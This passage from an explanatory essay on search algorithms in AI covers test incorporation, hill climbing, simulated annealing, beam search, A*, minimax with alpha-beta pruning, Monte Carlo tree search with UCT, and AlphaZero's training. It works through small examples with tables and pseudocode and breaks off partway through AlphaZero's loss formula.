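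These derivations depend heavily on the path-extending generator. A generator that picks complete plans at random does not build them in steps, so it cannot use a preference about steps. Bennett and Dietterich acknowledge this and conclude that a full theory would have to explain which tests can be moved into which generators. Some of the power of heuristic search therefore comes from building candidates piece by piece, a choice that is not derived from the test.

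### Why hill climbing refutes the hypothesis

Simple hill climbing takes any step that improves its position and stops when no step would. Bennett and Dietterich tried to derive it from their procedure for "find best" problems but could not.

In the original test, a position is best if no other position anywhere is better. A hill climber stops on much weaker evidence, that no position one step away is better. This is enough only if the landscape has a single peak and no flat stretches. Consider five positions in a row:

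| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

A climber that starts at position 1 and moves one place at a time stops at position 2, because both neighbours are lower, and never finds the height of 9 at position 4. If it can move one or two places at a time, it can go from position 2 to position 4, and it will end up there wherever it starts. Allowing the longer moves reduces the number of peaks in the landscape from two to one, although the heights and the way of comparing them stay the same.

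Whether a space has a single peak therefore depends on both the generator and the test. Bennett and Dietterich define the property roughly as follows: if a position is better than every position one move away, it is better than every other position in the space. The generator determines which positions are one move away and the test determines which are better, so studying either alone would not reveal whether the property holds. Someone has to notice that it does and then rewrite the test from "no position is better" to "no neighbour is better". This rewriting is not test incorporation, because it moves nothing into the generator.

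Once someone has rewritten the test, incorporation can move it into the generator. The solver stores a single position and replaces it only with a better one. When the generator runs out of steps to try, the current position must satisfy the new test, so the solver doesn't need to apply the test.

Dietterich and Bennett found another gap in the brothers example. Everyone has exactly two biological parents, so a good program would stop looking for more after finding two. Incorporation cannot produce this stopping rule, because the test checks only whether two people share a mother and a father, not how many parents each person has.

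Bennett and Dietterich concluded that their hypothesis was false but that a general theory might still work if it also allowed ways of reformulating the test. This addition weakens the theory. The original claim was interesting because it relied on one narrow operation. If programmers may also reformulate the test however they like, it is hard to think of a method they could not derive. A useful version would have to specify which reformulations it allows.

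### The universal weak method

In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell (1983) took a different approach to the weak methods, looking for a single way of organising knowledge that would produce suitable search behaviour from whatever a system knew about its task. As Bennett and Dietterich describe it, the result was a small core program to which a user adds sets of rules. The rules affect one another only through preferences about what to do next, so a user can add knowledge just by adding rules. For example, adding a rule that gives preference to higher-scoring positions would produce hill climbing, without anyone having to specify that method.

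Bennett and Dietterich objected that this does not explain how weak methods become strong ones, since people still have to write the additional rules. Laird and Newell had already expected the scheme to break down at some point as knowledge of the task became more complex, but did not know where. Unlike Bennett and Dietterich, though, they wanted to explain how one system can behave in many ways depending on what it knows, which does not require a history of how each method developed. Their approach also has no trouble with hill climbing, because it does not have to derive the existence of a single peak. The system climbs whether or not there is one, although it may get stuck.

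### Gaining speed and losing flexibility

The naive solver's one great advantage is that changing the test is enough to give it a new problem. The generator that tried whole numbers in 5x + 3 = 2x + 18 can also solve x³ + x = 30, finding x = 3 on its fourth attempt. The rearranging generator is much faster on the original kind of equation but cannot solve this one, because adding, subtracting and dividing cannot isolate x.

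In Dietterich and Bennett's account, a solver is easy to modify as long as its test is separate. Once the test has been incorporated into the generator, a programmer who wants a different goal may have to redesign the generator. In the extreme case, the solver has no test left, which matters for any definition of search that requires an explicit objective.

Programs can move the test into the generator themselves. Dietterich and Bennett imagine a second program that looks for the fastest solver that still gives the right answers. No such program can work in every case, because no program can determine whether two arbitrary programs always give the same results. A limited version could make one safe improvement at a time, although it might spend more time making the improvements than they save.

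*Learning to Search* (Langley, 1985) describes a related working program, SAGE, which begins with a weak search method and learns rules for proposing moves. One of its tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. When a move turns out to lie on a path to the solution, SAGE learns to propose similar moves. It also learns to avoid moves that lead into loops or dead ends.

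SAGE improved in six domains and could apply what it had learned to larger versions of the same task. It had more difficulty when the starting position or the goal changed, and managed this kind of transfer in only one case. Learned rules that encoded part of the goal would produce this difficulty, though a changed starting position can cause trouble for other reasons. AlphaZero, a much later program, trains its move generator on the results of its own searches.

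### Recognition in place of search

Expert chess players are Newell and Simon's main example of people who have replaced search with knowledge. Research on chess masters suggested that they can recognise about 50,000 patterns of pieces, each linked to suitable actions. A master who sees a familiar weakness in the opponent's position thinks at once of the moves that exploit it, and can ignore most other moves. This helps explain why grandmasters search such small trees.

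Algebra needs only a few rules because its structure is so regular. Newell and Simon suggested that in a domain without that regularity, knowing a large number of patterns may be the key to intelligent behaviour. A rare pattern can carry a great deal of information if it is closely tied to the structure of the problem. They treated this as a possibility to investigate case by case, since experience with programs that had such knowledge was still very limited. Newell's 1969 chapter had already listed recognition as a difficulty, because if people solve hard problems by suddenly recognising the answer, a theory of search methods may not explain their ability.

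A master's patterns are also fallible, unlike the rules of algebra. Subtracting 2x from both sides never loses the solution, but a move that usually works in a certain kind of position may be a blunder in a particular one. Masters therefore calculate some lines to check the moves that occur to them. This check is also approximate. Simon pointed out in 1973 that the "best move" in chess is well defined in principle, but in practice a program has to maximise a rough estimate of a position's value, and the move with the highest estimate may not win. A generator that learns from such estimates can also learn their errors.

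Suppose the rules of chess changed so that the player whose king was checkmated won. A program that searched through the legal moves and scored the results could adapt fairly easily by changing how it scored them. A player who relied mostly on recognition would keep thinking of moves that were good under the old rules, and would have to learn new patterns or go back to searching.

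## Hill climbing, beam search and best-first search

Hill climbing, beam search and best-first search differ in which candidates they keep. Hill climbing keeps one, beam search keeps a fixed number, such as five or a hundred, and best-first search keeps every partial candidate it might still extend. A search can't return to a candidate it has discarded, so this choice affects which mistakes it can undo as well as how much memory it needs.

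### Hill climbing

Hill climbing starts with a complete candidate, however poor, and improves it through small changes. A candidate's *neighbours* are the candidates that one such change can produce.

```
current = any complete candidate
repeat
    look through the neighbours of current
    if one of them is better, make it current
    if none of them is better, return current
```

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, call this method "iterative improvement" and give examples from computer design. One task is to divide a set of circuits between two chips. Signals travel slowly between chips, so few wires should cross from one to the other. Putting every circuit on one chip would avoid crossings, but there is usually no room. The search therefore minimizes the number of crossing wires plus a penalty for dividing the circuits unevenly.

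A small version of the problem has four circuits, P, Q, R and S. Five wires join P to Q, five join R to S, one joins P to R and one joins Q to S. The penalty is twice the square of the difference between the numbers of circuits on the two chips.

| First chip | Second chip | Crossing wires | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, R | Q, S | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| R | P, Q, S | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| R, S | P, Q | 2 | 0 | 2 |

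Suppose each change moves one circuit to the other chip, and the search starts from the first row. Moving P gives the second row, which raises the cost from 10 to 14. The wiring is symmetrical, so moving Q, R or S instead also gives a cost of 14. No neighbour is better, so the search returns the first row, although moving P and then S would have lowered the cost to 2. The first row is a *local optimum*, a candidate that has no better neighbour but is not the best overall.

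As with the longer steps in the previous section, a different set of changes would remove the trap. Swapping P and S leads straight from the first row to the third. But a programmer seldom knows in advance which changes a problem needs, so the usual remedy is to run the search several times from random starting points and keep the best result. If the hill climber takes the first improvement it finds, a random start leads to the best arrangement of these four circuits one time in three, and five runs find it at least once about 87 per cent of the time. A hill climber that compares all the neighbours and takes the best one succeeds from three starts in four.

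In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky points out that hill climbing is attractive mainly because the work of choosing a direction grows only in proportion to the number of things one can adjust. With a hundred circuits, each step requires checking only a hundred single moves, although there are more than 10^30 ways to divide the circuits. Neural network training depends on the same advantage, since it also improves one complete candidate, the current set of weights, by small changes.

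Hill climbing requires a solver that can use comparisons between candidates to choose what to try next. Minsky argues that without this ability, knowing which of two candidates is better is no improvement on exhaustive search. Comparisons can guide the choice only if good candidates lie near other good ones, in whatever sense of "near" the generator uses. Hill climbing doesn't help with the bicycle lock because the codes next to the right one fail as completely as the rest, so comparing them doesn't show which code to try next.

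In many hard problems, a small change makes either no difference to performance or a very large one. Minsky called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. The "mesa" in mesa-optimization is a different word. Minsky thought that for really difficult problems, finding any significant peak at all was usually a bigger obstacle to hill climbing than false peaks, which people often blamed for its failures. Restarting from random points doesn't help much when significant peaks are hard to find.

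Hill climbing fits generate-and-test fairly well, since one part produces complete candidates and another evaluates them. But the evaluation compares each candidate with the current one, not with a standard that an answer has to meet. The search returned the arrangement costing 10 because it had no neighbours left to try, not because that arrangement passed a test that the one costing 14 failed. From another starting point, the same procedure would have rejected the arrangement costing 10 for a lower-cost one.

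### Accepting worse candidates

Simulated annealing modifies hill climbing by sometimes accepting a worse candidate, but less and less often as the search goes on.

```
current = any complete candidate
T = a high temperature
repeat until current no longer changes
    pick a neighbour of current at random
    d = cost of the neighbour - cost of current
    if d is zero or less, make the neighbour current
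    otherwise make it current with probability exp(-d / T)
    every so often, lower T
return current
```

The name "simulated annealing" comes from metalworking and crystal growing. To grow a good crystal, one melts the material and cools it slowly, spending a long time near the freezing point. Rapid cooling leaves many defects because the atoms settle into whatever arrangement is nearest. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare ordinary hill climbing to rapid cooling. They took the acceptance rule from a procedure that Nicholas Metropolis and others devised in the 1950s to simulate atoms at a given temperature, and replaced the atoms' energy with a candidate's cost. The temperature T is then only a setting, in the same units as the cost.

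In the example with four circuits, leaving the local optimum means accepting a rise of 4, from 10 to 14. The chance of accepting it depends on the temperature T. If T stays fixed for long enough, it also determines how much time the search spends in each arrangement.

| T | Chance of accepting a rise of 4 | Time at cost 2 compared with time at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | about 2 times as much |
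| 2 | 14% | about 55 times as much |
| 1 | 2% | about 3,000 times as much |

The last column follows from the Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of a candidate falls exponentially as its cost rises. The National Research Council's *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) describes how the Metropolis method draws samples from this distribution, so that at a low temperature a sample is very likely to be an optimal candidate. At T = 1 the search strongly favours the best arrangement in the long run, but a search that starts in the trap rejects about 54 moves on average before accepting one that leads out. At T = 10 it leaves the trap at once but soon returns. Starting at a high temperature and lowering it slowly can provide some of the quick escape and some of the long-run preference for the best arrangement.

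Kirkpatrick and colleagues also observed that the search settles the broad features of a solution at high temperatures and the details at lower ones, so nobody has to divide the problem into large and small decisions beforehand. They tried the method on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. They used up to several thousand cities, while exact methods at the time could handle a few hundred at most.

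Simulated annealing sometimes replaces the current candidate with one that scores worse, so the evaluation alone does not determine which candidate is kept. The objective stays the same throughout the run, but anyone who tried to infer it from a few moves could easily get it wrong, especially early on.

### Beam search

Many problems require building a candidate one piece at a time. The quickest method, *greedy* search, takes the best-looking piece at each step and never revises the choice. Suppose a speech recognition program must identify a two-word phrase. It assigns the first word a probability of 0.6 of being A and 0.4 of being B. The most likely second word has a probability of 0.5 if the first was A, and 0.9 if the first was B. The probability of a phrase is the product of its two word probabilities.

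A greedy program chooses A and ends with a phrase whose probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The best phrase beginning with B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but the program discarded B before considering the second word. If it had kept both first words, it would have extended both and returned the better phrase. Beam search keeps a fixed number of candidates, k, at each step, and k is called the *beam width*.

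```
beam = [the empty candidate]
repeat until the candidates in beam are complete
    extend every candidate in beam by one step, in every possible way
    score all the extended candidates
    beam = the k candidates with the best scores
return the best candidate in beam
```

Beam search with a width of one is greedy search, and with a width large enough to keep every candidate, it is exhaustive search, one level of the tree at a time. Between these extremes, the width limits how many candidates are scored. In a tree with ten branches at each node and ten steps, a beam of five scores fewer than 500 candidates, while the tree has ten billion leaves.

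A wider beam can still lose the best answer. Suppose there are three possible first words, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and their best continuations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The resulting phrases have probabilities of 0.20, 0.175 and 0.225. A beam of two discards the third word after the first step, so it returns the phrase with probability 0.20 instead of the one with 0.225. In problems where some candidates are dead ends, beam search can fail to find any solution, because it may keep only dead ends and drop a candidate that would have led to a solution.

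Beam search comes from Harpy, a system that Bruce Lowerre built at Carnegie Mellon University. Reddy recounts in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that a group of scientists including Newell set a target in 1971 for systems that understand connected speech. Within five years, a system was to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary and get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Carnegie Mellon's first attempt, Hearsay-I, used best-first search and made errors in 69 per cent of sentences over a range of tasks. Its second, Dragon, searched every path through a network of permitted sentences and so always found the one that best matched the sound. Dragon cut the error rate to 51 per cent but was roughly five to ten times slower.

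According to *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Lowerre's doctoral thesis, Harpy grew out of a comparison of the design choices in these two systems. It kept a network like Dragon's but followed only a few of the best paths through it. In Reddy's account, Harpy kept only the best path and its near misses at each decision point, which limited the exponential growth without backtracking. Harpy met the target in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, got 5 per cent of meanings wrong, and ran about ten times faster than required. Other changes, such as preparing the network in advance, contributed to these results, so the figures don't measure the effect of the beam alone.

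It isn't entirely clear whether Harpy's beam had a fixed width. Pieraccini, Lee and colleagues write in *Implementation Aspects of Large Vocabulary Recognition* that the original algorithm kept a fixed number of paths. A later approximation, they write, avoided sorting the paths by keeping every one whose score was within some threshold of the best. Reddy's phrase "near-miss alternatives" sounds more like the threshold version. Unlike a fixed-width beam, a threshold beam widens when scores are close and narrows when one candidate is well ahead. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, first words scoring 0.6 and 0.4 would both survive, but if they scored 0.9 and 0.1, only the higher-scoring word would.

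Beam search has a clear generator and a clear evaluation, but it fits generate-and-test less neatly than hill climbing does. Most of the candidates it evaluates are incomplete, such as half a phrase, and so could not be answers. Whether it keeps a candidate also depends on how the others score. A candidate scoring 0.4 stays in a beam of two if only one other scores higher, but drops out if two do. Beam search also advances several candidates in parallel, whereas Newell and Simon's human subjects seemed to follow one line at a time.

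Pieraccini and colleagues point out that the candidates in a beam are all equally long, so their scores are comparable. The probability of a phrase can only fall as it gets longer, so if lengths differed, a finished phrase at 0.36 would rank below an unfinished one at 0.4, even if every way of finishing the second would bring it below 0.36.

### Best-first search and A*

Best-first search compares candidates of different lengths. It keeps a *frontier*, the set of partial paths it has produced but not yet extended, and always extends the one that looks most promising. If that path starts to look bad, the search can return to one it left much earlier. Pohl (1970) places the idea in a line of work running from the Logic Theorist to the Graph Traverser, Doran and Michie's program for searching graphs with a heuristic estimate.

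The best-known version is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. They wanted to combine two traditions. Mathematicians had algorithms that always found the shortest path through a weighted graph, but paid little attention to how much computation this took. Writers of heuristic programs used knowledge of a particular problem to reduce computation, but generally could not guarantee the shortest path. A* uses such knowledge and still guarantees the shortest path, provided the knowledge meets one condition.

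For each node n that it reaches, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost of getting from n to the goal. Their sum estimates the cost of the cheapest complete path that goes through n.

```
frontier = [the path that contains only the start]
repeat
    if frontier is empty, report failure
    take the path with the lowest f out of frontier
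    if it ends at the goal, return it
    otherwise put every one-step extension of it into frontier
```

The full algorithm also records the cheapest known route to each node, so that when two paths meet, it can drop the dearer one.

The condition is that h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Straight-line distance meets this condition for road journeys, because no road is shorter than a straight line. Suppose a driver can go from the start to any of three towns, X, Y and Z, and the straight-line distance from the start to the goal is 7.

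| Town | Road from the start (g) | Straight line to the goal (h) | f | Road on to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 9 | 11 | none |

A* has the first three numbers for each town once it extends the start, but it gets a road in the last column only when it extends the path to that town. The search then goes as follows.

| Path taken out | Its f | Path added | Frontier afterwards |
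|---|---|---|---|
| start–X | 7 | start–X–goal, f = 10 | start–Y (9), start–X–goal (10), start–Z (11) |
| start–Y | 9 | start–Y–goal, f = 9 | start–Y–goal (9), start–X–goal (10), start–Z (11) |
| start–Y–goal | 9 | none | the search ends |

After the first of these steps, A* has a complete route to the goal in its frontier, at a cost of 10. It does not return that route, because the path to Y has an f of 9 and might lead to a lower-cost one. The path to Y does lead to a lower-cost route, and the search returns it. The path to Z stays in the frontier and is never extended.

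Both parts of f matter here. A search using only h would go to X, the town nearest the goal, and then straight on to the goal, returning the route that costs 10. A search using only g would find the route that costs 9, but it would explore Z first because Z is the closest town to the start. This second search is A* with h set to 0 everywhere. That h satisfies the condition, since 0 is never too high, but it makes no use of geography.

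If h is too high, the guarantee fails. Suppose the estimate for Y were 8 when the road is 5 long. The f of the path to Y would then be 12, and A* would select the route through X first and return it.

Hart and colleagues prove that the condition is enough, as long as no step costs less than some fixed amount above zero. Suppose A* were about to return a route costing 10 when a route costing 9 existed. The frontier must still contain an initial part of the cheaper route. Its f is the known cost of that part plus h, which does not overstate the cost of the rest, so f is at most 9. A* always takes the lowest f first, so it would have taken this path before the route costing 10.

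They also prove that any other algorithm that guarantees the shortest path and has no better information must extend at least the nodes that A* extends, apart from some ties. This result requires the estimates to be consistent, meaning that h at one node can't exceed the distance to any other node plus h at that other node.

A search that extends few nodes can still take a lot of work, because calculating h takes time too. Take a town 3 miles west and 4 miles south of the goal. Calculating the straight-line distance, 5 miles, requires a square root. Hart and colleagues suggest that half the sum of the two distances, here 3.5, might be better in practice. It is quick to calculate and never too high, but it is less informative, so the search may extend a few more nodes. The whole sum, 7, is just as quick to calculate and often leads to less searching. However, it can be higher than the true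 road distance, so the search will usually find the shortest route but might not.

The bigger drawback of A* is its memory use, since the frontier can grow as fast as the tree. But keeping the frontier also lets it recover from a misleading start. In the example where a beam of two returned a phrase with a probability of 0.20, a best-first search that always extended the most probable candidate would still have the third option for the first word in its frontier. After the search extended the other two, that word's probability of 0.25 would be the highest in the frontier, so the search would extend it and reach a phrase with a probability of 0.225. It could then stop, because adding words never raises a probability and every other candidate is already lower.

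### Scoring a path and accepting a solution

A* evaluates a path in two ways. The value of f determines which path to work on next, and the *goal test*, which checks whether a path ends at the goal, determines whether the search can stop. The path to X had the lowest f of the three towns, but it was not a solution. Its f of 7 was a forecast that proved too low, since the cheapest route through X cost 10. A forecast like this can be wrong without doing much harm, and here the search wasted one step.

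When a path reaches the goal, h is 0, so f is the path's actual cost rather than an estimate. The numbers in beam search change meaning in a similar way. The 0.6 for A is the probability of one word, and it helps decide what the search keeps. The 0.30 at the end is the probability of a whole phrase, and it helps decide what the search returns. The greedy program went wrong by treating the probability of one word as if it were the probability of the whole phrase.

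The goal test does not identify the best route either, since the route through X also ends at the goal and would have passed. A* returned the route through Y because it tests only the path with the lowest f, so the guarantee depends on both the ranking and the test. Of the three families, A* comes closest to Newell and Simon's definition of a problem, because it has a generator and a separate pass-or-fail test. In their terms, f belongs mostly with the generator, since it controls the order in which paths appear.

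The driver wants a route with a low total cost, and the estimate h is useful only because it helps to find one. Another estimate could replace h without changing the goal of the search. A number that ranks candidates in a search program may therefore measure the program's objective, or it may be only a guess about where to look.

| | Hill climbing | Beam search | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a complete answer | a partial answer, as long as its rivals | a path from the start |
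| Generator | make a small change to the current answer | extend everything in the beam by one step | extend the path with the lowest f by one step |
| Evaluation | compare a neighbour with the current answer | rank the extended candidates by score | rank paths by f; test for the goal |
| Memory | one answer | up to k candidates | the whole frontier and the cheapest known route to each node |
| End and result | no neighbour is better; the current answer | the candidates are complete; the best in the beam | the path with the lowest f ends at the goal; that path |

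## Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search

A driver who plans a route with A* can follow all of it, because nobody else chooses the turns. In chess the opponent replies after each move, so a player who looks six moves ahead can play only the first, and the rest of the search only helps to judge that move. Newell and Simon noted in passing in their Turing lecture that search in chess serves to test proposed solutions, not to generate them.

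On this view, the candidates are the legal moves in the current position, usually about 30, and any chess program can list them. Testing them is the hard part, because a move is good only if it holds up against every reply. Abram Demski writes in *Selection vs Control* that evaluating a move's quality directly would take far too much computation, so programs estimate it by searching for good moves in the positions that follow. Most of the search tree is therefore part of the test, which itself contains many smaller searches.

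### Minimax

Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has two replies to each. An evaluation function scores the six resulting positions, and higher scores are better for White.

| White's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Black wants a low score, so A is worth 3 to White, B is worth 1 and C is worth 2. White plays A. The position scoring 9 does not affect the choice, since Black would not allow it. This procedure is called *minimax*, and in a deeper tree it works back from the bottom in the same way.

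```
value(position, depth)
    if depth is 0 or the game is over, return the evaluation
    find value(next position, depth - 1) for every legal move
    if White is to move, return the highest of these
    if Black is to move, return the lowest of these
```

Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked out how to do this for chess. In principle, a program could follow every line of play to the end of the game and score the results using only the rules. Shannon put the number of such lines at about 10^120, so the program has to stop early and estimate the result.

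Shannon's example evaluation function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts Black's total from White's. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. A king counts 200, more than everything else together, so no other gain can make up for being checkmated.

A program with an exact evaluation function could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, which gives two ones in each column, so the player about to move will lose. Nobody knows such a rule for chess, and looking further ahead partly makes up for that.

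### Alpha-beta pruning

White can reach the same decision without looking at all six scores. Suppose the program examines the table row by row, from left to right. It finds that A is worth 3. One reply to B leads to 1, so B is worth at most 1, whatever the other reply leads to. White will therefore prefer A to B, and the program can skip the 7. The 5 in the last row doesn't rule out C, so the program has to look at the 2 as well.

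This is *alpha-beta pruning*. Alpha is the highest score White can guarantee so far in the search, and beta is the lowest score Black can hold White to so far. When alpha is at least as high as beta, the program stops examining the current position. In the example, alpha is 3 after the program has examined A, and beta falls to 1 at the first reply to B.

Unlike beam search, which can throw away the best answer, alpha-beta always finds a move with the same value as full minimax would. How many positions it skips depends on the order in which it examines them. If the program had examined the 2 before the 5, it would have skipped the 5 too and examined only four positions. In the order B, C, A, it would have had to examine all six.

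*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives the best-case count for larger trees. If every position has w moves and the depth d is even, the program must examine 2 × w^(d/2) − 1 leaves. With ten moves at each position and a depth of six, that is 1,999 leaves out of a million. A program with a fixed time limit can therefore look almost twice as far ahead.

To get close to this, a program has to try good moves first, although finding good moves is the purpose of the search. Programs therefore search to a depth of one, then two, then three, and so on. They store the best move found for each position in a table and try it first in the next, deeper search. The repeated shallow searches add little work because most of a tree's nodes are at the bottom. The table also saves work when different orders of moves lead to the same position. According to Plaat, the first move that strong programs try is the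 best one in more than 90 per cent of positions.

Alpha-beta does not evaluate every candidate completely. The search shows only that B is worth at most 1, and B might be worth −50. The test of one candidate also depends on the results of testing others. The program rejected B because it had already found that A was better. If A had been worth 0, the same reply to B would not have been enough to reject it.

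### Shannon's two types of program

Shannon called a program that examines every line to a fixed depth *type A*. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at a microsecond each. A fixed depth can also cut a line off in the middle of an exchange. If the last move examined is White's queen taking Black's queen, the evaluation function puts White nine points ahead, even if Black is about to recapture.

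A *type B* program adds two functions. One checks whether a position is quiet enough to evaluate, and the program continues the line if pieces are under attack. The other estimates whether a move is worth exploring, giving high values to checks and captures. The program requires higher values as it looks further ahead. Shannon based this design partly on de Groot's work, in which chess masters thought aloud. In one position, a master considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in all.

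Searching only the moves that look promising can change the answer, which alpha-beta does not do. Shannon warned that moves that seem to give away a piece are often very strong, so a careless filter would miss them. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A but have some of type B's selectivity.

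### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax worked much less well for Go. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) explains that Go has many legal moves and long games, and that nobody had found a reliable way to evaluate an unfinished position. But a finished game is easy to score, so a program can play random moves from that position to the end of the game many times. The proportion of wins estimates how good the position is.

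Scoring a move by random games can overrate it, because the opponent in those games moves at random. Suppose a White move wins against 29 of Black's 30 replies but loses to the other. White wins about 97 per cent of the time against random replies, but a competent opponent will find the winning one. *Monte Carlo tree search* addresses this by keeping a tree of the early moves and playing more of its random games through the moves that do well for the side making them.

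```
tree = the current position
repeat until time runs out
    selection: go down the tree, choosing a move at each position,
        until a position has a move that is not in the tree
    expansion: make that move and add the new position to the tree
    simulation: play random moves from there to the end of the game
    backpropagation: record the result at every position on the path
return a move from the current position
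```

Suppose selection follows a white move and a black reply, expansion adds another white move, and White then wins the random game. Backpropagation adds one visit to each of these three moves. It records a win for White's two moves and a loss for Black's. The next selection uses these records, so a black reply that often loses gets fewer visits.

### The UCT rule

Selection has to divide its visits between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried, which might turn out to be better. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed a rule called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In the form that Winands gives in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the program chooses the move with the highest value of

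mean + c × √(ln N / n)

The mean is the move's average result, from 0 for always losing to 1 for always winning. N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. ln is the natural logarithm, which grows slowly.

Suppose a Go program has visited a position 100 times and tried three moves there. With c = 1, the calculation is as follows.

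| Move | Visits | Mean | √(ln 100 / n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corner | 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| side | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| centre | 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

Although the centre has the lowest mean, the program chooses it because ten games are weak evidence that the move is bad. If the next four games from the centre are all losses, its total falls to 0.86 and the program switches to the side. With c = 0.4, the totals at the start would have been 0.71 for the corner, 0.66 for the side and 0.67 for the centre, and the program would have chosen the corner.

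While the program doesn't try a move, that move's n stays the same and N rises, so the move's total slowly increases until the program tries it again. The program never stops trying a move permanently, but it spends a shrinking share of its visits on moves that keep losing.

This also lets an average approach the minimax value. In the earlier chess example, Black's two replies to B lead to 1 and 7. If the program visits them equally often, the average is 4. If it makes 90 per cent of its visits to the reply that is better for Black, the average is 1.6, and at 99 per cent it is 1.06. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that the chance that UCT chooses a wrong move falls towards zero as the number of simulated games grows.

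They also tested UCT on artificial games, including trees with two moves at each of 20 levels, which have about a million leaves. UCT settled on the right move after examining about as many leaves as alpha-beta. When the program simulated all moves equally often, its error rate remained substantial however long it ran.

By 2014, according to Winands, Monte Carlo tree search programs could beat a top professional at Go with a handicap of four stones, whereas a decade earlier, Go programs had needed twenty. Monte Carlo tree search did less well at chess. Browne and colleagues report that this may be because chess has many traps, positions where one side can force a win within a few moves. Minimax will find any trap within its search depth, but Monte Carlo tree search averages results, so it can miss a trap until it has visited the losing line often enough.

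UCT comes from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines without knowing which pays best. The gambler keeps every payoff, so each bad choice costs money. For a game program, a bad move in a simulated game wastes only time, because only the move it finally plays matters. UCT may therefore use too few simulated games to compare the leading moves. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue from theory and experiments that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for programs that must choose their next move.

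### Why programs return the most-visited move

When time runs out, the program could return the move with the highest mean, as Kocsis and Szepesvári's version does, but many programs return the one with the most visits. Suppose one move has won 406 of 700 games (58 per cent) and another 8 of 12 (67 per cent). A move that wins half its games will win at least 8 of 12 about one time in five, so the higher mean could easily be luck. The mean over 700 games is much more reliable. A move also gets that many visits only by continuing to do well as the program examines stronger replies to it.

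Under UCT, this sort of disagreement does not last. The move with 12 visits has both a higher mean and a larger exploration bonus, so the program would rank it above the other move at the next selection. It would then either keep winning and collect more visits, or start losing and end up with a lower mean. The two rules disagree only because time ran out before the program could test the move further. The Go program Erica continues searching when the most-visited move does not also have the highest mean. Browne and colleagues report that this raised its winning rate against another program from 47 to 55 per cent.

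The number of visits to each move records how the program spent its time, but it also determines which move the program chooses. No test distinguishes the right move from the others, and the search has no natural stopping point. Winands notes that the basic method approaches the correct value of a position but cannot prove that it has found that value.

### AlphaZero's search

DeepMind's program AlphaZero replaced both the random games and the handcrafted evaluation with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network with two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, and the *value* predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. People often call these outputs the policy network and the value network.

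AlphaZero's search goes down a tree as before, but when it reaches a new position, it runs the network once instead of playing random moves. It uses the network's value as the result and stores the policy's probabilities to guide later visits. If the game is over, it uses the actual result.

The selection rule favours moves with a high mean value, a high probability and few visits. In the standard version, called PUCT, the program chooses the move with the highest value of

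mean + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where p is the policy's probability for the move. If the program has visited a position 100 times, an untried move with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 5c, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.1c. The policy thus steers the search away from most legal moves without forbidding them. In training, AlphaZero also adds random noise to the probabilities at the top of the tree, so that it sometimes explores moves the policy dislikes.

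Other programs use the network to exclude some moves from the search entirely. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) describes a version of MuZero for problems with too many possible actions to list. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. This version samples some actions and searches only those, so it cannot choose an action outside the sample, however good.

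### Training on the results of search

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, running 800 simulations for each move. In one position, the policy may assign the highest probability to a knight move, but the search finds that a queen move leads to better positions.

| Move | Policy before the search | Visits | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| knight | 0.5 | 160 | 0.2 |
| queen | 0.3 | 560 | 0.7 |
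| pawn | 0.2 | 80 | 0.1 |

The shares in the last column are the search's result, π. AlphaZero makes its next training move at random according to these shares, and the game continues. At the end, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

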